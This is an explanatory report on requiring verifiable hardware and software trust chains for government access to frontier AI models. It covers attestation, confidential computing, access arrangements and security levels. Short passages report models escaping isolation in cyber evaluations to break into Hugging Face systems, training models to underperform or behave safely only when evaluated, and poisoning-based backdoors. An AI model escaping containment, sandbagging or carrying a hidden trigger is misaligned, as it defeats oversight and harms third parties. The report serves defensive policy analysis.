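# Requiring a Verifiable Hardware and Software Trust Chain for Government Access to Frontier AI Models

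## What government access means and what a trust chain is

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for AI developers to show the US government their most capable new models, known as frontier models, before releasing them. The valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent. Giving officials early access can mean trusting certain machines, and the people who run them, to keep the weights from being stolen. For the security of those machines, the order asks only for "appropriate" protections.

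A trust chain is a series of linked pieces of evidence that a computer can check one by one. It starts with the identity of a chip and continues through firmware (the low-level code that starts the hardware) and software to the model, the keys that unlock it and the logs of its use. A developer or agency that made access conditional on a trust chain would refuse access to any machine that could not produce this evidence. This requirement is a proposal. No published US rule requires a trust chain for government access to a frontier model, and the government has not published its own rules for that access.

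### What the order provides

In section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave three departments 60 days to build the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

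Their first task, in 3(a), was to set up a classified benchmarking process to test models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that federal policy had earlier relied on the amount of computation used in training. Developers can calculate that figure themselves, but they can't work out the result of a classified test. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* tells developers of models with significant cyber skills to expect to have to ask the government whether their models are covered, and 3(b)(i) gives them a way to ask.

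Under section 3(b)(ii) of the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Release to those partners may come well before public release. Access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", which the order does not detail further. A trust chain would be relevant mainly to the cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements. It could show that a server runs software that prevents administrators from copying the weights, but it could not stop an official from telling a colleague what the model did.

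Under section 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins pointed out that the order does not define "trusted partners."

Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. A trust-chain condition does not conflict with that limit if it governs how officials receive a model that a developer has chosen to share. A rule requiring every developer to pass its model through an attested government system before release could conflict with it. Section 5 contains the usual disclaimer that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer whose weights leaked from an agency server therefore could not sue on the basis of 3(b)(ii) alone, and effective protection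 has to come from a separate agreement, other law or the technology.

### The unpublished framework

The framework that the three departments had to design by 1 August was supposed to provide the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that, according to a White House official, they met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Outsiders had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. The official said that the White House did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified.

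On Tuesday 4 August officials took invited companies through the document, and people briefed on the meetings described parts of it to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. By their account, it applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national security risk". It does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the models would be stored in high-security environments, though it is unclear from the account whether developers or officials would store them. Detailed logs would record who accesses the models, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". A mix of administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

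The employees in question could be the developer's or the government's. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the phrase to mean the developer's own staff, who would lose some or all use of their model while the government evaluated it. If the limits apply to the developer's staff, the trust chain must include the developer's own servers during the window, but if they apply to officials, it can cover only the machines through which the government reaches the model.

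None of this amounts to a trust chain. A high-security environment might be a guarded room full of ordinary servers, and an access log is only as reliable as the system that writes it. The reported terms would allow hardware checks but don't require them.

The restriction to closed models may not last. At the same August meetings, officials told the industry that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). A trust chain would have much less to protect with these models, because their weights are public once released.

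Four months later, the framework is still not public. Officials told firms in August that they would not release it, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The reviews went ahead anyway, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither side is required to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place.

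The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) sets out the case. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "very partly" revealed. On 13 October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still described it as unreleased.

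Then, on 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The Information reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest description of the records is in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), on a little-known site. One record is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. Officials used another 28, mostly emails, to tell AI labs which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished.

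The government invoked the exemption for classified national-security information, among other grounds, for the seven-page document. This seems inconsistent with the White House official's August remark, which treated the framework as unclassified. Seven pages is also short for a text that has to cover designation, access, protections and partners, so any technical requirements for the receiving machines are probably brief or in another document.

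The White House's publications since then concern the companies' own conduct. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises a one-page accord, signed by six of the companies on 29 September, that promises safety policies, audits and third-party evaluations. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, from 3 December, reports milestones that include an external auditor by the end of the year and minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. These milestones cover how the companies oversee their models but do not address the machines on which officials examine a model.

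### Two kinds of access

"Government access" has two meanings in this debate, and a trust chain does a different job in each.

During the access window, officials examine a model that its developer has not yet released. Such testing predates the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has been the main government body for it and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The developer bears the risk, so it needs assurance about the government's servers, administrators and contractors, but the public record provides little.

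So the developer would withhold the model unless the government used an attested machine. The drafters of the framework could also write this condition into their rules for agencies, so that each developer wouldn't have to negotiate it alone. A developer has less bargaining power if it isn't free to refuse, and critics such as Conner and the Center for American Progress argue in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Officials have a smaller interest of their own in knowing that the model they examine is the one the company will ship. They reportedly encouraged companies in August to submit versions as close to release as possible.

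The second meaning is ordinary use, in which an agency uses the model as a tool, for instance to search its own networks for flaws. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that administration officials had pressed for wider agency access to Anthropic's Mythos for that purpose before the order came out. Section 2(c)(iii) of the order directs CISA to make it easier for agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, to access cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate."

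Three days after signing the order, Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also directs them to work with industry on data-centre security. This is the closest these official documents come to the subject of a trust chain, though the connection is loose.

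When an agency uses a model, the risk is to the agency. It depends on a supplier's weights, servers and updates, and wants to know that nobody has tampered with them. The agency would require a trust chain in its purchase contract, and the supplier would have to produce the evidence for it.

Anthropic has been in both positions at once. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, while the Commerce Department maintained an agreement to test its models before deployment. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* treats this as a sign of institutional inconsistency. It may be, but the two departments also faced different questions, because Commerce was receiving Anthropic's secrets and the Pentagon was judging whether to rely on Anthropic's products. A trust chain on Commerce's servers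 would not have helped the Pentagon make that judgment.

### Who has argued for hardware-based trust

The most direct argument for hardware checks in this setting came from Camellia Chan, chief executive of X-PHY, a company that sells hardware security. In May, while Trump's order was still a draft, she warned that gathering the most capable models inside government review environments would make those environments immediate targets for espionage. She argued that if the main defences were in software, one successful break-in could expose the whole system. Compare the Cloud's *Trump AI cybersecurity directive draws concern over hardware security gap*, which reported her argument, presents a hardware root of trust, meaning security enforced in the chip, as the remedy.

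X-PHY stands to gain if governments agree, as does Eclypsium, which sells tools for checking firmware. Eclypsium's *Securing the Foundation* calls hardware and firmware the "missing layer" in discussion of the order and ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. It covers federal infrastructure in general and contains nothing specific about the 30-day window.

The Congressional Research Service, which has nothing to sell, supports Chan's premise. It also warned that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors, though it did not propose a hardware remedy. That remedy has less support from outside the vendors. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has urged chipmakers to build roots of trust and anti-tamper features into AI chips, according to OODA Loop's *On Chip Security Becomes Policy*. The center was concerned about adversaries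 compromising chips during design, manufacture or distribution, which overlaps only partly with the access problem.

The premise also supports the remedy less strongly than Chan's argument suggests. A start-up check won't detect an attacker who exploits a flaw in approved software, because the approved software is still what started. An official with a valid login doesn't need an exploit. Hardware-based checks are good at catching a narrower problem, which is a machine on which somebody has replaced the firmware or the operating system. Software running on top of those layers is badly placed to notice the change, so the case for using hardware to check for it is sound.

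### One server, accepted or refused

Suppose a server in a government data centre is to run a covered model during the access window. The developer has sent the model as an encrypted file and kept the key. The server can't decrypt the file until the developer's key service releases the key, which it does only for a machine in a known state.

The preparation starts at the factory. The server contains a security chip with its own pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays inside the chip and signs data, and anyone can use the public key to check the signatures. The chip's maker vouches for the pair by issuing a certificate. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body that writes many of the standards in this area, describes the same arrangement.

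When the server starts, it first runs code that the maker fixed in the hardware. This code and the security chip form the *root of trust*, which everyone has to assume works correctly because nothing runs earlier that could check it. The code computes and records a hash of the firmware before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The recorded hash is called a *measurement*. The firmware then measures the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the program that will run the model. Because each layer is measured before it runs, a malicious layer cannot prevent its own measurement.

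It cannot rewrite the record afterwards either. The security chip holds a running value *r*, and while the server is on, software can change that value in only one way:

*r*(new) = H(*r*(old) ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the latest measurement, ‖ means joining two values end to end, and H is the hash function. After three layers the chip holds H(H(H(*r*₀ ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₃), where *r*₀ is a fixed starting value. Altering the firmware changes *m*₁, so an attacker would have to find a later input that brings the chip's value back to the approved result, which is infeasible if the hash function is secure. The scheme depends on hash functions and digital signatures remaining secure, and AI companies have recently made discoveries in cryptography. Reuters reported that the White House assessed on 3 December that these pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

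Now the server has to convince somebody else. The *verifier*, a service that checks evidence, sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the running value, and the server returns the report with the certificate and the list of measurements. This is *attestation*. The random number stops anyone from replaying last week's good report. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, recomputes the running value from the list, and compares each measurement with its *reference value*, the approved measurement that somebody recorded in advance. With invented values, cut to four characters, two days might look like this:

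| Layer | Reference value | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 7c1e | 7c1e | 42b9 |
| Operating system | a904 | a904 | a904 |
| Program that runs the model | e35d | e35d | e35d |
| Outcome | | key released | key refused |

If someone installs different firmware on a server that previously passed verification, the server fails the next check because the new firmware's hash is not on the approved list. The verifier cannot tell from the hash whether the firmware is a spy's implant or a manufacturer's security patch that nobody has yet added to the list, so it rejects the server in either case.

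The *relying party*, here the developer's key service, acts on the verifier's result. The Trusted Computing Group gives this role to the verifier itself, which grants or withholds privileges based on the result. Separating the two roles is useful for government access because a developer may be willing to let an outside body do the checking while the developer keeps control of the key. Someone must still act on the result, because, as the group points out, a verifier adds no security if it only records its results in a log nobody reads.

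Refusals have drawbacks too. The group warns that one faulty attestation signal can put hardware worth millions of dollars out of use, and that large AI clusters have almost no spare parts. Losing a few days to a mistaken refusal would also hurt a review that has at most 30 days.

Acceptance is only as reliable as the reference values it depends on. A matching hash shows that the server runs a particular piece of software, but somebody has to audit the code or publish it for inspection to establish whether that software is trustworthy. The Trusted Computing Group concludes that if a state compels a cloud provider to run compromised software, an unexplained hash is worthless to the customer. In the access window, the state itself may operate the server. A developer that accepted the agency's list of approved hashes without knowing what software they represented would gain very little over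 taking the agency's word.

A clean start also doesn't keep the weights private afterwards. Once the server receives the key and decrypts the model, an administrator with enough control over an ordinary machine can read the weights from memory. *Confidential computing* is designed to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area, usually a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and neither the host operating system nor the people who run it are supposed to be able to read its contents. The signed report then covers what is in the protected area, and the developer has fewer layers to trust.

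Frontier models run mostly on accelerators, the specialised AI chips beside the main processor, so the protection has to cover those as well. Newer accelerators support an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected virtual machine, which keeps the host out of that path. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that a malicious host can still infer, or even influence, what happens in the protected area through side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation. Some customers leave the defences against this to the operator, while others want to inspect them. A developer whose weights sit on an agency's server has reason to want to inspect them.

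## Choosing how the government gets access and what must be proved

A developer can avoid most of the risks of an agency's server by not sending the weights there. The executive order leaves that choice open. In its client note *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale expects the handling of weights to require careful negotiation.

The government can get access to a model in three main ways. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let officials send it queries. The two sides can use a dedicated environment, which is a sealed set of machines at a cloud provider or in the developer's data centre. Or the developer can copy the weights to government machines, possibly on a classified network. Each option puts a different party at risk, so the two sides have to choose one before anyone writes a technical specification.

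### Queries to the developer's servers

How much officials can learn from queries depends on what the developer exposes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. The developer can also offer a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters around the model. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators access to all the internal computations.

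In black-box testing, evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on their prompting skill. The method is also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a particular trigger. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can provide some deeper access through an application programming interface (API), the software channel that carries requests to the model, or by inviting evaluators to its premises. The weights stay where they are in both cases. The drawback of an API is that the developer decides which tools it offers.

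Officials who only send queries never hold a copy of the weights, but they could still try distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites this case. It rates the risk of model theft as medium for query access and high for anyone who can read the model's internals. Across all the risks it considers, it rates queries among the safest forms of access and permission to change the internals as the most dangerous, because that permission allows someone to plant a backdoor or strip out safeguards. Google supported the study. The ratings are indicative and do not cover government regulators, so they apply only roughly to an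 agency like the NSA.

The larger problem with queries is keeping the evaluator's prompts secret from the model's owner. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that an ordinary API shows the owner these prompts in plain text. The owner can promise not to log them, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. If the prompts later enter training data, even by accident, the test stops measuring anything useful. If the prompts are classified, the developer's staff might also learn what the government knows.

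Here the developer has to attest to the government. Officials want to know that they are testing the right model and that the server does not keep their prompts. Commercial services already offer something close to this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, its standing instructions and the program that runs it. An agency could compare a server's signed report with a policy like that before sending its first prompt.

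### A dedicated environment

In a dedicated environment, each side tries to keep something secret from the other. Trask and colleagues tested this arrangement in a pilot published in November 2026. Google supplied a lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit evaluator, brought prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects that included cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The model and the prompts went into a protected virtual machine with a single Nvidia H100 chip on Google's cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

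In the general procedure, one party starts the machine but gains no special power over it except to switch it off. Each party then requests a signed report from the machine and checks it independently. If the measurements match, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both over encrypted connections. After both parties approve the test code, the machine runs it and releases the result to whichever party they agreed on.

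The approval step is difficult because each side may want to hide part of its code as well as its data. Trask and colleagues propose that hidden code may call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the machine. Code for running a model consists largely of standard mathematical operations from public software libraries, so a developer could in principle work within that restriction.

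Google could not meet this standard in the pilot. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only public components was too big a job, so some code was included without inspection, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system from its source code and get an identical hash, because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

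That last gap matters most for government use. The design is supposed to keep data secret unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped check the evidence, so AVERI was hiding its prompts from a company that filled most of the roles it had to trust. An agency with classified prompts would want a cloud provider with no stake in the model, or at least its own verifier.

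Evaluators can run any test in this environment that both sides approve, and deeper tests are possible because the weights are on the same machine, but each new test adds code to review. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review. A 30-day window leaves little time for either. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and 30 calendar days contain only about 21. The parties would therefore have to finish the legal agreements and most of the code review before the window opened.

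The weights are at more risk than they would be on the developer's own servers, because a cloud provider's staff may have physical access to the machine and an outsider may find a flaw in its protections. The largest models also need many linked machines, a case Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

### Weights on government machines

The best arrangement for evaluators is for their agency to hold the weights. They can then run any test without the developer's approval or knowledge, and classified prompts stay on networks built for classified material.

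Sending the weights to a government data centre is the worst option for the developer, because the potential thieves then include the agency's administrators, its contractors and any foreign service that gets into its network. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) includes several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. After Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A government data centre would be much better guarded than a university laptop. But Meta also had no technical control over the copies it had sent, and attestation tied to a key could give a developer some.

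The government therefore has to attest to the developer, which creates difficulties for both. A list of measurements reveals exactly which software versions a classified system runs, which would help an attacker. A machine on an isolated network cannot answer a live challenge from the developer's key service, so someone has to carry the challenge and the reply between networks, or both sides have to trust a verifier inside the isolated network.

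The agency also needs some of this evidence for itself. When OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, announced a format for such records, it pointed out that having the weights does not prove that the approved model ran unmodified.

### Which claims to demand

The table below sorts the claims that might have to be proved. A claim is essential if the arrangement fails without it, useful if it supports another check, and pointless if it protects nobody.

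| Claim | Queries to the developer's servers | Dedicated environment | Government machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be convinced | Government | Both sides | Developer |
| Hardware origin: the chips are genuine | Useful: supports the model's hash | Essential | Essential |
| Firmware: only approved versions started | Useful: supports the model's hash | Essential | Essential |
| Software: only approved programs run | Useful: shows how the server treats prompts | Essential: shows what could leave the machine | Essential: shows whether administrators could copy the weights |
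| Model identity: this is the agreed model | Essential | Essential | Useful: the agency can hash its own copy |
| Key custody: who can unlock the weights | Pointless: the developer keeps its own keys | Essential | Essential |
| Logging: who did what, and when | Useful: helps both sides spot misuse | Useful, if the log leaves out the prompts | Essential: the developer has little other evidence of use |

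The entries for queries assume that the prompts are not secret. If the prompts are secret, the hardware, firmware and software claims all become essential, because the agency relies on the server to hide them from the people who run it.

An agency needs to know which model it is testing even when its prompts are harmless, because a test of the wrong model is useless. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes special hardware that could, among other things, prove that an evaluation is running on the relevant model. A cheaper substitute is for the developer to sign a statement of the model's hash, which an auditor can later compare with the hash of the model the company releases. An agency that wants proof during the test also needs to verify the lower layers, because a server with altered firmware could report a false hash.

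When officials only send queries, the weights stay with the developer, so a trust chain adds no protection for them. The developer would be proving to the government that it protects its own weights. It may have good reasons to run attested servers anyway, but those reasons have little to do with government access.

### Matching the demand to the attacker

How strict the proof should be depends on who is likely to attack. RAND's 2024 report, the usual reference on this, defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop.

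| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures most relevant to a trust chain |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, with keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Frequent comparison of machines with an approved baseline |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, and monitoring logs protected in hardware |
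| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation and mathematical verification of key hardware |

To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND then generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. The levels are cumulative, and the higher ones require multiple independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

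A model becomes "covered" because of its cyber capabilities, so foreign intelligence services are the obvious thieves. That suggests a minimum of SL4 for any machine that receives the weights, which is also the lowest level at which RAND calls for confidential computing. RAND counts less secure copies of sensitive data as a distinct route of attack, so an agency's copy should be at least as well protected as the original. But requiring SL5 of the agency achieves much less if the developer is at SL3, because a thief can steal the weights from the developer instead.

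Attestation is only a small part of any security level. RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. An agency with flawless attestation could still fall short of SL3 because it has no programme for catching insiders.

An agreement should also list the specific security measures it requires, because "SL4" alone leaves more room for dispute. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

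The levels also give little help to a developer deciding how far to trust the government agency it is dealing with. In analyzing state attackers, RAND mostly assumes a foreign government stealing in secret, though it acknowledges that companies face a harder task where their own intelligence services have a history of operating domestically.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by the team that developed the security levels, later proposed a national effort to reach SL5. Two documents from 2026 give different impressions of how close it is.

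The first is a draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their design places "weight enclaves", which run only tested and signed code, inside a network with no outside connections. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep anyone from extracting the weights even if the other defences failed. They also find gaps in current chips. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack. Current chips also do not prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out.

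The second, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), concludes that SL5 facilities for running trained models can be built now with proven technology. The two documents conflict less than they seem to, because the draft standard has to accommodate a company's research and training, while RAND's facility only runs finished models, on fixed software, with little connectivity and restricted physical access.

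A facility like that would suit an agency with a standard set of classified prompts, but it would frustrate evaluators who write new tools every day or want to retrain the model. RAND is still urging people to start detailed designs and prototypes, so an agency with a model arriving next month can't count on having such a facility.

### The case for leaving the weights with the developer

The simplest option is to leave the weights where they are. Even at SL2, RAND recommends keeping every copy on a small number of controlled and monitored systems, and each agency that receives a copy adds another system to protect. If officials query the model instead, the developer does not have to assess an agency's firmware or negotiate over its keys, and testing can start on the first day of the window. Charnock and colleagues note that working on site can give evaluators much of the depth they would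 otherwise get from a copy.

The drawback of API access is that it restricts classified testing. WilmerHale notes that the order adds classified evaluation by national security agencies, which the Commerce Department's earlier arrangements with developers did not include. Those earlier tests could run through an API, but a classified prompt cannot go to an ordinary commercial server because the government allows classified material only on systems it has approved. For example, to test properly whether a model can find a secret flaw in a military network, officials may have to describe the network, and that description is itself classified. If they removed the sensitive details, they would be testing something else.

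The developer could build an approved facility and staff it with people who hold security clearances. This keeps the weights under the developer's control, but it takes time and money, and smaller companies may not be able to do it. It also gives the developer a chance to learn what the tests contain. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that a developer who knows the content of an evaluation could train a model to underperform on it, or to behave safely only during the evaluation. Officials who expect to reuse their prompts on the company's next model have reason to hide them even from its cleared staff.

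Even so, querying the model through the developer's interface seems like the right default. An agency that wants more access should have to identify which tests need classified prompts or tools that the interface cannot offer, and the developer should transfer the weights only for those tests. If the prompts are sensitive but unclassified, a dedicated environment may be enough, as long as someone other than the developer checks the evidence.

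### What a perfect chain would leave unproved

People with permission to use the model can misuse it even if every measurement matches, every key is where it should be and the log is complete. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the security levels from weights to the know-how behind a model, notes that some secrets can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Evaluators with deep access would see some of that know-how. Hurel and colleagues add that stolen passwords and accounts left open too long make every kind of access more dangerous.

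A start-up check misses flaws in approved software, and such flaws are common. RAND counted almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities reported over about a decade. Outside inspection of the code is also incomplete. Trask and colleagues concede that nobody outside the chipmaker can rebuild the lowest layers of a processor's firmware, so everyone else has to trust the chipmaker for those layers.

A model with a matching hash can still be unsafe. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned text to the training data. It cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters. If the developer records the hash after training, the approved weights already contain the backdoor, so the model will pass every later hash check and evaluators will have to find the backdoor.

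Finally, the chain cannot show that a model will stay in its test environment. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That could work for changes that the machine measures again while it is running. It would not catch a model that exploits a flaw in approved software without changing the measured files. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They exploited weaknesses in the infrastructure around them.

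## Checking the origin of the hardware and its firmware

The key service in the earlier example released its key because a security chip had signed a good report. That decision relied on the chip being genuine and being in the server the agency had ordered. Before the server goes into use, someone has to check both, as well as the firmware in every other part that could interfere with the model. Buyers call this stage acceptance testing.

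The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a guide to checking the origin of hardware and firmware, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34). In it, Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) describe how they and several manufacturers built the checks and tried them out on laptops and general-purpose servers. An AI server would go through the same steps, with many more parts to check.

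### Identity keys and the list of parts

The security chip in the earlier example is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), built to a Trusted Computing Group standard. The maker's certificate covers the chip's built-in key, called the *endorsement key*. The certificate proves who made the TPM but nothing about the machine around it.

The company that builds the server issues a *platform certificate*. A factory tool lists the server's parts, with their makers, models and serial numbers, and the company signs the list together with a reference to the TPM's certificate. Nobody can pass the list off as describing another machine, because the other machine's TPM has a different key.

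Manufacturers store the keys for these certificates in different places. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) gives the server an extra identity key whose private half can't leave the TPM. Dell's servers keep the equivalent key in the management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that administrators use to run the server remotely. Management controllers have a poor security record, so a buyer should ask whether a break-in to the controller would expose the identity key.

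Many chips in a server have no TPM to vouch for them. For these the Trusted Computing Group has a lighter standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). The chip contains a secret number, *s*₀, that only its built-in start-up code can read. That code hashes the first piece of firmware, *c*₁, and combines the hash with the secret in a one-way function F. The firmware receives the result and repeats the step for the next piece:

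*s*₁ = F(*s*₀, H(*c*₁)), *s*₂ = F(*s*₁, H(*c*₂))

Each layer derives a signing key from its own value, and the layer below issues a certificate that contains the key and the firmware's hash. Altered firmware gets a different key and a certificate with the wrong hash. The design also helps after an attacker steals *s*₂ through a bug in *c*₂. Patching *c*₂ produces a new value, which the attacker can't compute without *s*₁.

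AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, so that chipmakers could build the same design into their processors and accelerators. It uses DICE to create its keys. Outsiders can inspect the design, but they still have to trust that the chipmaker manufactured it faithfully. Some cloud companies also put their own security chips in their servers. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (Rajwade, 2026) describes two of them, Google's Titan and Microsoft's Cerberus.

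### Comparing the delivered server with the list

Diamond and colleagues recommend isolating a new machine from the main network until it passes verification. Dell's tool first checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, then challenges the server to prove that it holds the matching private key. If either check fails, the tool stops. Otherwise it compares the installed parts with those listed on the certificate and reports any swapped or removed parts. It needs no network connection, which suits classified sites.

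Comparing serial numbers is a weak test on its own, because a counterfeiter can copy them. A part with its own key can give better evidence. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages a server can use to request a signed report from each device inside it, just as the verifier requests one from the server. Recent accelerators support SPDM. The Seagate hard drives in NIST's project used much the same exchange over a different interface.

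A valid signature proves only that some genuine device answered. A compromised server could forward the challenge to a genuine accelerator in another rack and return the accelerator's reply. To rule that out, the verifier has to match each device's certificate to the particular part the manufacturer installed.

NIST's team also deliberately gave Intel's tool the parts list of a different machine, and later the wrong platform certificate, and it rejected both. When they changed a simulated part in a virtual machine, the monitoring software detected the change. These results are evidence that the tools catch ordinary discrepancies, but much weaker evidence that they would catch tampering by a skilled attacker because, as Diamond and colleagues state, the project was not a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. One of the tools came from the NSA, which offers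 it only for testing and development.

### Firmware, signatures and start-up

The buyer next needs a firmware inventory that lists each device's firmware version, its hash and a reference value to compare the hash with. Ideally, the device's maker would publish the reference value. For the Seagate drives, NIST's team received the values directly and built them into the tool. This works for one supplier but would be laborious for a server with parts from dozens of suppliers.

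A buyer without reference values can scan a new machine and treat the result as the baseline. Eclypsium's scanner did this in NIST's project, and it also flagged outdated or unexpected firmware. A baseline works well for detecting later changes, but if someone tampered with the firmware before the first scan and the scanner doesn't recognise the tampering, the malicious firmware becomes part of the baseline.

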